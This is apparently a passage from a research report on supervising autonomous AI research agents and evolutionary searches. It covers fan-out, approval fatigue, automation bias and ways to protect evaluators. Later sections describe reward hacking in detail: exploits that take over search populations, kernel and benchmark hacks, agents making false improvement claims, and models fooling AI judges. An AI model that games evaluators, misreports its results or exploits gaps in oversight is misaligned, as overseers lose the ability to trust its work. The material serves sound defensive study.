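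The number of attempts may matter too. Suppose 1% of all the methods an agent might try are good, and an expert recommends an area where the share is 5%. The expert has a 70% chance of being right, and if they are wrong the area contains no good methods. If the agent never leaves the area, its chances of finding at least one good method after n independent attempts are:

| Attempts (n) | Free search | Search limited to the expert's area |
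|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 120 | 70% | 70% |
| 150 | 78% | 70% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the same advice can help a short search and hold back a long one. Letting the agent abandon the advice reduces the harm. Chen and colleagues told agents to give the human idea a fair try, then drop it if something else clearly worked better. Wen and colleagues spread the risk by giving different directions to different agents.

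Some constraints push a search towards new ideas. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that an AI judge rated surprising. The winning methods matched or beat the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the surprising method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### How far the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues tried the agents' two best methods from the chat data on other tasks. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding.

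The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while according to the full report it had scored 0.78 in the original setting. Both accounts suggest that the simple way the researchers applied the method may partly explain the result.

The methods in the later study transferred better. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results didn't generalise. Humans chose to use several different benchmarks, and that choice seems to have mattered more than any human suggestion about the training method.

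Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. People restricted the search to creating training data, with no new training methods. After about 60 hours, the improved model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is promising, but it isn't an independent test because the score came from the same kind of audit that had guided the search.

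### The case for co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that researchers should build AI systems to do research with people, an approach they call co-improvement. Many laboratories instead aim for systems that improve themselves. Under co-improvement, people would take part at every stage, from choosing problems and building benchmarks to designing experiments and analysing errors.

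Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster because people and AI systems currently have different strengths, and AI is "not mature enough yet" to improve itself fully. Major advances have often needed new data and new methods together, as when the ImageNet image collection and the AlexNet neural network changed computer vision. Finding such combinations took people much work and many dead ends. Weston and Foerster also expect co-improvement to be safer, because people who take part at each step have more chances to notice that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. They don't test either claim, but they propose measuring how well AI systems collaborate and training them to do it better.

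The Anthropic results support a different division of labour, in which people design the evaluations and agents search for methods. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers who work on well-defined problems have less time for vaguer questions that need human judgement more. They also suggest that agents may not need to be good at choosing ideas if they can test many of them cheaply.

The two sides agree that people should help decide what to measure, but they disagree about whether people should stay involved once a good metric exists. The evidence so far favours giving agents a lot of freedom at that stage. Li and colleagues accept that agents can already automate some of this kind of work, and they chose benchmark creation because it is less well defined.

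AutoBenchmark tests the job that Wen and colleagues would leave to people. Its agent had a metric to lower and five criteria to meet, but these didn't fully capture what makes a benchmark worth having, and human direction helped. People therefore need good reason to trust an agent's metric before they leave the agent to work alone.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper, explains why that trust can be misplaced. Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This is a reason to be careful about autonomous research, but it also weakens the safety case for co-improvement, because having people at every step helps only if they can recognise the errors.

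Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Weston co-wrote both the AutoBenchmark paper and the case for co-improvement, and the Anthropic studies used Anthropic's own models as researchers.

### What would settle the dispute

A fair test would vary the amount of direction on a fixed problem, repeat each condition several times, and judge the results on measures not used in the search. It would also count the cost of researchers' time. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers used for training. An idea that takes a researcher eight hours therefore costs about as much as 300 agent-hours, more than the 240 that five agents use in the full 48 hours. To be worth its cost, the idea would have to help more than running another team of agents.

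The test would also need to include several generations of models. If direction helps weaker models more than stronger ones on the same task, its value is probably shrinking. In the existing studies, assigned directions helped Claude Opus 4.6 and human ideas didn't help Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing these results can't show whether direction is losing value, because the task, the kind of direction and the access to earlier research also differed.

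Li and colleagues expect their results to change as models improve, and they predict that training agents to work with people will increase the advantage of collaboration. Both could happen, because a stronger agent may need less advice but make better use of a detailed brief. The researchers used only Muse Spark 1.1 to build the benchmarks, although in the same paper they tested newer models on HackBench, a benchmark for AI monitors. A good first test of the predictions would be to have those newer models build benchmarks at each level of direction.

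## How many running searches can one person supervise?

Research agents often run in groups. Wen and colleagues had nine working at once. One person can't watch all nine, so they have to move from one to the next while the others work unattended. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for partly autonomous machines, checks on them, and steps in when something goes wrong. Researchers who studied it with robots proposed a simple formula for how many machines one person can handle.

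### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and on how much attention it then needs:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

Suppose a research agent can run for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it runs, the person has time to visit nine other agents, so they can supervise ten in all, a fan-out of 10. If each visit takes 15 minutes, they have time for only three others, and the fan-out falls to 4. To supervise ten again, they would need agents that can run unattended for 135 minutes.

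Olsen and Goodrich count programming and reprogramming a robot, as well as checking on it, as part of the attention it needs. They warn that a more independent machine may need so much instruction that the person has less free time. Searches can have the same problem. If a specification takes a working day to write and the search then runs for two, the fan-out is at most 3, however rarely the person checks the search while it runs.

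A high fan-out isn't valuable in itself. Slowing every machine down would raise it without getting any more done, because people can leave a slow machine alone for longer.

### Queues and switching costs

The formula assumes that each agent needs attention just as the person becomes free. In practice, several agents may need help at once. A standard queueing model shows the effect. Say unattended periods still average 45 minutes and visits 5, but both vary randomly (following exponential distributions), and an agent that needs attention stops until its visit is over. The results are:

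| Agents | Running on average, perfect timing | Running on average, random timing | Average wait for a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 27 minutes |

With ten agents, random timing reduces output by the equivalent of one and a half agents, even though the person is busy only 83% of the time. Adding five more agents recovers most of that loss but keeps the person busy 98% of the time. Agents beyond those fifteen add almost no output. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same plateau for robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo report evidence from simulations that operators may be more effective when working below their maximum capacity.

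Agents that keep working while they wait don't lose time, but their mistakes can build up. In Baum and Laux's terms, a gate creates a queue, while a switch lets an agent keep working unsupervised.

Moving between agents also takes time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide attention time into four parts: checking all the robots to see which one needs help, recalling that robot's goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command takes little of the time. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows.

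Suppose each visit takes 5 minutes plus half a minute for every other agent the person has to keep track of. With seven agents, a visit takes 8 minutes, so visiting the other six takes 48 minutes, longer than an agent can run alone. The limit is therefore six agents, down from ten.

False alarms also lower the fan-out. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the usual formula ignores them. If every agent raised one false alarm between real ones, and each false alarm took 5 minutes to dismiss, the attention time would double and the fan-out would fall from 10 to 5.5.

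The formula also treats the agents as independent. If one agent needs another's results, a delay to the first can hold up both.

### How long can a search run unattended?

The unattended time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long each one ran before it reached its goal or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than users actually left the robots alone. Videos showed that users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. Users also set short-term goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. The researchers therefore switched to measuring how long a robot made progress between commands.

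Fan-out therefore depends on people's trust in the machine as well as the machine's ability. People who trust it too little check it more often than necessary, and those who trust it too much leave it alone after it has started to fail.

Excessive trust is a particular danger with searches. In Olsen and Wood's example, a robot that hits a tree stops, and its supervisor can see that it needs help. But a search that finds a flaw in its evaluator keeps running, and its score rises. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with robots, which may approach a target quickly while entering a dead end they will have to back out of.

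If checking a search takes half an hour and each search can run properly for an eight-hour working day, one person can supervise 17 searches at once (a fan-out of 17). If searches typically start exploiting their evaluator after one hour, the fan-out drops to 3. The score curve may look equally good in both cases, so a supervisor who relies on it can't tell which number applies.

### What developers do when they supervise agents

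Software developers already supervise agents as part of their daily work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers described four forms of oversight. The first, "a priori control", is setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete. The second, "co-planning", is drafting a plan with the agent and breaking the task into small parts. Some developers also wrote the central piece of code themselves when the agent's plan missed the point. The third is monitoring the agent while it works, and the fourth is reviewing what it produced.

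The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small. For production software, developers usually chose tasks that took an agent a minute or less. A few described runs of 15 to 25 minutes, mostly for prototypes or among heavy users.

Small tasks are easier to check, but they leave little time to supervise anything else. If an agent works for one minute and its result takes five minutes to review, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 1.2. The interviews can't show whether these developers would watch a search that runs overnight.

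Developers who noticed trouble during a run often relied on simple signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. One developer found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent had accumulated so much context that it started doing things he hadn't asked for.

Two developers found it inefficient and unreliable to correct an agent partway through. One said that the agent didn't recover even when he gave it the right context, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. A likely reason is that the failed attempt stays in the agent's context and keeps influencing the agent until a restart clears the context.

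Two people's experience is weak evidence for a general rule, and the AutoBenchmark experiment is evidence against it, since three instructions given halfway through its run helped a great deal. But those instructions came during a planned pause between rounds, after a person had seen detailed results. Restarting also loses much less work on a one-minute task than on a search that has run for two days. A supervisor could restart such a search from its best programs, provided those programs don't depend on the flaw that made the restart necessary.

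### Why review becomes the bottleneck

The developers talked about reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. One developer spent a long time working out how the code functioned in order to make a very small edit, such as changing a font size. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program while fixing one fault.

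Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure review times, but the fan-out formula shows how quickly long reviews reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. At the reading speed assumed earlier, 1,000 lines of code take two hours to review. If an agent writes them in 45 minutes, the fan-out is about 1.4, so a person who supervises ten such agents can't be reading all of their code carefully.

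Some developers still insisted on reviewing the agents' code where mistakes would be serious. One read and approved every line because his colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes they only wanted to demonstrate.

Most of the developers took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, diagrams or lists of functions for anything odd. When they lacked the knowledge to judge a result, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature written in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

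These shortcuts have different weaknesses when a search produced the code. Passing a test is weak evidence if the search used the same test to choose the winner. Reading a plan is also less useful for an evolutionary search, because selection can produce programs very different from what anybody planned.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If they always make the same errors, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and the second agent adds nothing. The same problem arises for AI monitors.

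Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could examine everything. The interviews can't show how well the shortcuts work, because the researchers didn't check the projects for faults the developers had missed. The participants also worked mainly at well-resourced companies and had enough experience to recognise many bad results, so less experienced users might have less success with the same shortcuts.

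### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Having an agent ask for permission before it acts is a useful alternative to constant monitoring only if the person considers each request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses two reasons people may not. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

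The mammogram experiment that EDPS cites measured automation bias, but the evidence about approval fatigue is less direct. In early 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how people use its agents. Compared with beginners, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have learned that a few well-timed interruptions work better than constant approvals, or they may have grown tired of the requests. Counts of approvals and interruptions can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show how many harmful actions got through.

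Fatigue can make even an important request useless. Suppose an action would cause a loss L if it went wrong, and the probability of that is p. A person who looks at the request recognises the danger with probability r, and their time costs c. Leaving aside good actions that they wrongly refuse, asking them is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to delete a shared dataset. There is a 1% chance that this is a mistake, which would cost $10,000, and an attentive researcher would catch the mistake 90% of the time. Asking the researcher therefore saves an expected $90. Ten minutes of checking costs $25 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, so the agent should ask. If unnecessary requests tire the researcher and the catch rate falls to 20%, the expected saving drops to $20 and the same request is no longer worth making.

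### Which decisions should reach a person?

Having a person approve every action, which looks like the most cautious scheme, suits a single agent that takes a few consequential steps. It can't cover a search in which thousands of harmless attempts precede each useful result. If ten agents together take 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approvals alone take the person more than eight hours a day, and 30 seconds is too little time to understand a complicated action.

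Requiring approval based on an action's risk and reversibility reserves the supervisor's attention for actions that could do lasting harm. If the dataset in the example had a backup, so that a mistake cost only $500, the expected saving from an attentive check would be $4.50, and the agent could go ahead without asking. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, applied a version of this idea by asking for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requiring the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refusing some high-risk tasks.

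This scheme works only if somebody recognises the risky actions in advance. A rule might require approval for deleting files but not for changing a scoring function, which could invalidate an entire search. Many individually harmless actions can also add up to something harmful. People therefore need to revise the rules when an incident reveals a gap.

An agent can also decide when to ask a person, which helps in situations that no rule covers. Foster describes this as weighing the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent proceed. Anthropic's measurements suggest that agents ask more often as tasks become more complex.

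An agent has to detect its own uncertainty before it can request help. One developer in the interviews estimated that agents were wrong about why they had done something 10% of the time, but sounded very confident regardless. An agent that has misunderstood its goal may detect no uncertainty and so never request help. Requests are useful as additional warnings, but a supervisor shouldn't take silence as a sign that everything is fine.

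In batch review, the supervisor reviews many decisions together at a set time, which reduces switching between tasks. Suppose a supervisor has to make twelve decisions about one search, each taking 2 minutes, and needs 5 minutes to recall the details whenever they return to it. Twelve separate interruptions take 84 minutes, while one session takes 29. However, the agents must either wait for the session or act before it. Acting first is acceptable only if the supervisor can undo the result.

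Batch review fits the inner loop of a search well. Most candidates affect nothing outside the test environment, so a person can review just the best results at the end of the day. Actions that reach beyond that environment, such as publishing a result or spending more money, need a check before they happen. A supervisor could combine the schemes by setting rules for irreversible actions, letting agents raise doubts at any time, and reviewing everything else in batches.

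### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it, so better scheduling won't be enough. They build on an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 and called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator practises less and loses track of the situation. When the machine fails, the operator has to handle a difficult case while out of practice.

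Agents may make this worse in several ways. They produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can study them. The person is often trying to get their own work done too, and pausing to check a step delays it. If nothing has gone wrong for a while, people start making quick, habitual decisions and find it hard to switch to slow, careful analysis in the middle of a task. Beginners who rely on agents may never learn the skills they need to notice a mistake.

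Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's reactions to them. If people approve work without examining it, their approvals could reinforce behaviour that a careful overseer would have stopped.

Under the proposed remedies, developers could add pauses at important points and design displays that help a person catch up with what an agent has been doing. Organisations that use agents could rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and give them regular work that keeps up their own skills. All of these measures take attention, so a company that adopted them would have to reduce its fan-out, assigning fewer agents to each person.

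Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, or from people using chatbots for tasks such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present their paper as a position to debate, and it includes no long-term experiment on people who supervise agents. They cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues several times, and Passi co-wrote both papers, so the two aren't independent. The argument is a good reason to test whether supervisors lose their skills, but it doesn't establish how fast this happens or how much it matters for supervising searches.

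Supporters of graduated autonomy accept that nobody can approve every action, so they want people to make decisions at a few defined points, chosen according to risk. An agent would start with tight limits and gain more freedom as it proves reliable. Instead of approving each step, people would then set limits, watch for warning signs and interrupt when necessary, as Anthropic's experienced users seem to do.

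Letting an agent earn freedom through a record of good behaviour addresses the volume of searches better than it addresses supervisors' declining skill. The record depends on people noticing bad behaviour. If supervisors become less careful, they find fewer faults, and the agent appears more reliable than it is.

Even with a genuine record of 300 randomly chosen actions without a fault, the rule of three allows up to ten faulty actions a day from an agent that takes 1,000. The true number could be higher, because automation bias may have led the supervisor to miss some faults.

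One way to test supervisors is to insert known faults into the work they oversee and record how many they catch. A falling catch rate would be a reason to assign fewer agents to each person, even if no one had found a real fault. The planted faults would need to resemble real ones, though, because catching an obvious mistake doesn't show that someone would notice a subtle exploit.

### What European law requires

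Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that this is difficult with agents, because people may not be able to follow their behaviour in real time or reverse their actions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent overseers, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does little to make these organisations carry out the provider's oversight measures. Article 14 also doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee, so a company could appoint a qualified supervisor and still give them too many agents to check. A search whose candidates stay in a test environment is easier to stop,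 since little is lost beyond unfinished work, but the supervisor must first notice that something is wrong. After a delay agreed in 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain uses in education and the justice system, so many searches for programs or mathematical constructions will fall outside them.

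## How can the evaluator be protected from the search?

If the candidates in a search are independent, an overseer who discovers that one of them exploits the evaluator can delete it and take the next best. An evolutionary search is harder to clean up because it builds new programs from high-scoring ones. By the time the overseer discovers an exploit, much of the population may descend from the program that used it.

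### How one exploit takes over a population

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) selects parents only from the top fifth of the programs, each with probability proportional to its score. It keeps only the highest-scoring programs in the pool.

This example applies that rule to circle packing, with invented numbers. The pool holds 100 programs, including one exploit, and the best honest programs all score 2.6. Each generation draws 100 parents, each draw produces one child, and the best 100 of the 200 programs survive. Four fifths of an exploit's children inherit the flaw, and no honest program improves. The table compares an exploit that scores 13, the total for 26 circles stacked on top of one another, with one that scores 2.7.

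| Generation | Exploits in the pool (score 13) | Their share of parents | Exploits in the pool (score 2.7) | Their share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 18 | 98% | 5 | 26% |
| 3 | 96 | 100% | 26 | 100% |

By the third generation, exploits fill the top fifth in both cases, so every later parent is an exploit. Exploits with a small advantage take over almost as fast as those with a large one because 20 exploits are enough to exclude all the honest programs. The search then spends the rest of its budget refining ways to exploit the flaw.

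*EvoMaestro* (2026) explains that many real systems divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately, and some also draw a share of parents from the lower-scoring programs. Both practices slow the spread of an exploit through the population. But islands periodically exchange their best programs, and an exploit is likely to be among them.

The danger also depends on the task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that unprompted reward hacking was about ten times more frequent on open-ended research tasks (30.5%) than on narrow ones (2.9%).

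### Freezing the evaluator and recomputing scores

The most basic defence is to keep the search from editing the scoring code, as AlphaEvolve does. The system in *EvoRank* (2026), which evolves programs that rank items, likewise lets the search edit only the marked parts of a file.

Freezing the evaluator also preserves any mistakes in it. *ThetaEvolve* notes that people have to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand before the search begins. It also reports several typos in AlphaEvolve's evaluation function for one mathematical problem. Because of these typos, the search optimised a slightly different problem from the intended one, without any program having to cheat. The ThetaEvolve researchers corrected the typos, so their results are not directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

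A candidate that can't edit the evaluator may still report a false result, so the evaluator should measure as much as possible itself, outside the environment the candidate controls. For example, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes an automatic grader based on the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The grader times the whole process from launch to exit, so a training script can't make its run appear faster than it was.

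The grader reads the model's prediction error from lines that the script prints. This is less secure, so the grader's rules require the script to measure the error on exactly 10,485,760 tokens (pieces of text) and print it every 125 training steps. A script that changes either the tokens or the interval fails. This rules out those two changes but not others, although the paper says it prevents the agent from designing hacks.

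Recomputing a score catches false reports, but not a flaw in the scoring method. If a packing evaluator doesn't check for overlaps, the stacked circles will score 13 on any computer.

### Hidden tests and several measures

Hidden test data keep a candidate from memorising the answers, but they can miss other hacks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-examined kernels, small programs that each perform a calculation on a graphics processor, which language models had written to run faster than a standard software library. The researchers corrected the speed used for comparison and tested the kernels on four kinds of hidden input. Two language models then read the code of the winners that had passed, and the audit confirmed six remaining hacks. The models had to judge whether each kernel performed every required operation and would be correct for any input, which no finite set of test outputs can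 establish.

Many reports on these searches don't describe even this much testing. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites Yang and Shi's audit of 27 systems that optimise code or settings for recommendation and ranking. The audit found no reports of how much any system's results varied between repeated runs on a sealed test set.

Using several measures helps if an exploit inflates only one of them, but the benefit depends on how the search combines the scores. Suppose an honest program scores 0.6 on each of three measures, while an exploit scores 1.0 on one and 0.1 on the other two. The geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used to score training methods, ranks the honest program higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.22 for the exploit.

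EvoRank instead keeps a "Pareto archive", which drops a program only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This preserves useful trade-offs between ranking quality and revenue, but it would also preserve the exploit, since no other program beats it on the measure it inflates. A minimum score on every measure would remove it. None of these rules helps if all the measures come from the same faulty data, because one flaw can then inflate every score.

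### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent with access to files and the internet may find the answer instead of working it out. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, reports that all four agent benchmarks used to test them had this weakness. Agents could find solutions in old versions of the code left in the task files or through a web search. The developers removed the old versions, had an AI judge check the finished runs for this cheating, and reviewed the results by hand. They found no significant reward hacking.

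Cutting off network access is a simple solution for a packing problem, but a research agent may need the network to find data and papers. A whitelist of sites is a compromise, though somebody has to know in advance which sites contain answers. Access limits also don't stop a program from exploiting a flaw using only the files it needs for the task.

### Checking a candidate before it can become a parent

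The defences above try to keep exploits from getting a high score. A further check can stop the search from building on exploits that get one anyway. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, May 2026) describes a search system called Vesper that includes this check. After a program receives its score, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't use flagged programs as parents for new ones.

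The researchers tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem, with the same limit on the text that the models could process in every run. They tried a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model as the program writer, with and without access to a database of earlier attempts. The weaker model did the checking in every case. These are the results from two runs per condition:

| Program writer | Access to earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
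|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger model | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker model | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Weaker model | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the check, the stronger model's runs produced "best" scores above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 afterwards to find the best valid packing. They write that the check improved the stronger model's results, but in their figures the score was tied in one comparison and lower in the other. With the weaker model, the check lowered the best score both times. They attribute this to checking using part of the budget, which left less for new programs. With only two runs per condition, these differences may be chance.

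The unprotected runs did surprisingly well, given how quickly exploits took over in the invented example. Perhaps they found their best packings before the exploits spread. Vesper also uses five islands and draws 30% of its parents from outside the top fifth, so programs that didn't exploit the evaluator could still have descendants.

Circle packing also makes it unusually easy to spot an impossible score. The circles can't overlap, so their total area is at most 1, the area of the square. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra:

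(sum of the radii)² ≤ 26 × (sum of the squared radii) ≤ 26/π

The sum of the radii therefore can't exceed 2.88. Before the search starts, users could set the evaluator to reject any higher sum, which wouldn't require an AI checker. But an exploit that scores 2.7 would still pass, and most problems have no such convenient limit.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more hacks and so need the check more. That is plausible, but they compared only two models on one problem. They also don't report the checker's error rate, so it may have flagged some sound programs and missed some exploits.

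Even a low error rate adds up over a long run. The stronger model's runs without the database averaged 26 flagged programs. If a checker catches 95% of exploits and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 26 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. Catching 99% would reduce this to 23%. One missed exploit may be enough to start a takeover, so a search also needs a way to remove the descendants of an exploit discovered later. A record of each program's parents makes this possible.

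A search can save money by checking only the programs that matter. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to ration a strong check when training a model to write code. In one experiment, the full test suite checks only a third of the answers that pass a weaker test. An evolutionary search could ration its checks similarly. If only the top fifth of programs can become parents, the search needs to check a program only when it enters the top fifth.

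The check should also be independent of whatever wrote the program. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a robot-control system that accepts a change for later versions only after a code inspection, tests that existing functions still work, and an official evaluation. They warn that a checker based on the same model would confirm the model's own errors. In Vesper's runs with the weaker model, that model both wrote and checked the programs, so the 0% hack rate is weak evidence that there were no hacks. The scores are better evidence, since none was impossibly high even without the check.

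### Looking for loopholes before the search starts

Repairing an evaluator takes less work before a search has spent days exploiting it. AlphaEvolve's critique agent checks a specification for known weaknesses, and other systems go further and attack the evaluator. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, which looks for flaws in agent benchmarks and repairs them before any agent runs. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced ten working exploits.

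*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a similar project in which separate agents attacked, repaired and solved 1,968 tasks done in a computer terminal. The project found 323 of them (16%) hackable. An AI judge confirmed the hacks, and people checked 49 of the tasks.

People who receive a list of 219 flaws have to decide which to repair first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which flaw a model will exploit first. They studied reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge of answers to maths problems. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket. For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers calculated its "exposure":

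exposure = N × p × f

The exposure of a kind of answer is N × p × f, where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers of that kind, and f is the probability that the judge accepts one. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 2% are of kind A and the judge accepts 60% of those, A's exposure is 3.1 rewarded answers per step. If 0.5% are of kind B and the judge accepts 90% of those, B's exposure is 1.2. The method predicts that the model will exploit A first, although B fools the judge more reliably.

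In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure came first, while the judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind in only 6. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one kind of answer by rule, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which of the other kinds came first. Repairing one flaw can therefore lead the model to exploit another. In several runs, the model later switched to a different flaw, which exposure at the start doesn't predict.

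Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare, which gave a large advantage to any exploit the evaluator accepted. People often use search for such problems, so testing an evaluator on easy ones could give false reassurance.

The model in these experiments was small, and originally only 19 of its 174,760 answers were the worthless kind. That was too few for exploitation to take hold, so the researchers had to train the model to produce them more often. Every flaw they counted as exploited had earned at least 234 rewards by then.

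An exploit needs far fewer successes to spread in an evolutionary search than in reinforcement learning, because a single high-scoring exploit can become a parent of later candidates. At the model's original rate, a run of 20,000 candidates would contain about two such exploits, and the chance of at least one would be 89%. That rate comes from a very different task, and the calculation assumes that the evaluator accepts every exploit, so it shows only that a flaw too rare to matter in reinforcement learning could still matter in an evolutionary search.

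### Deciding afterwards whether the gains were real

*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours, one processor and internet access to improve a basic language model's score on a chosen test. The agent may not train on the test questions or substitute a different model. An AI judge looks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the basic model's original score, which removes the benefit of cheating.

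Written rules don't always prevent cheating. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to check existing records of six models' runs on the benchmark for broken rules. A run with no reward hacking scored 1, and a run with one instance scored 0.5. The models' averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, so the judge found a violation in at least one run by every model.

Agents under pressure don't always cheat. In preliminary runs for *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents tried to improve a model's pretraining, the first stage of its training. None clearly cheated, even when the researchers told them that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration. The researchers tested only a few models, so this is weak evidence about agents in general.

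Shi and colleagues also compared the improvements that agents claimed with the results in the logs of 119 runs, which covered PostTrainBench, chip design and the NanoGPT speedrun. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. Even an agent that never cheats can build on a false claim and spread it through its later work, much as an exploit spreads through a population.

The audit relied on a language model to extract the claims from the records, although software checked every quotation. Rescoring the same records typically changed a score by 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, or by 0.08 with a different judge model. The method is therefore fairly stable, though that doesn't show it is right.

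Real gains can also be hard to distinguish from luck. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The best result reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Some of that gain is probably luck, since it came from the best of thousands of runs. Anyone judging such a record would want to repeat the winning method several times with new random starting values. They would also need to read the code, because an exploit would work every time.

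Human re-audits take a lot of work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of 138 software-repair problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem. If each review took half an hour, the 828 or more reviews took more than 400 hours. The engineers found tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the problems, even though three experts had reviewed each problem when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024. A search that used an evaluator with this fault would discard good candidates, and nobody inspecting only the winner would notice.

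## How can people check results they cannot read in full?

The engineers in OpenAI's audit had to review each software problem by hand because no quicker method could show whether the problem's tests were sound. Other results are much easier to check than to find, so people can rely on them without following the search that produced them.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries 2, 3, 5 and so on reaches the smaller one, 83, on the 23rd attempt, but someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. This difference in work grows with the size of the primes. If both have several hundred digits and are well chosen, no known method would find them from their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but multiplying them takes a fraction of a second.

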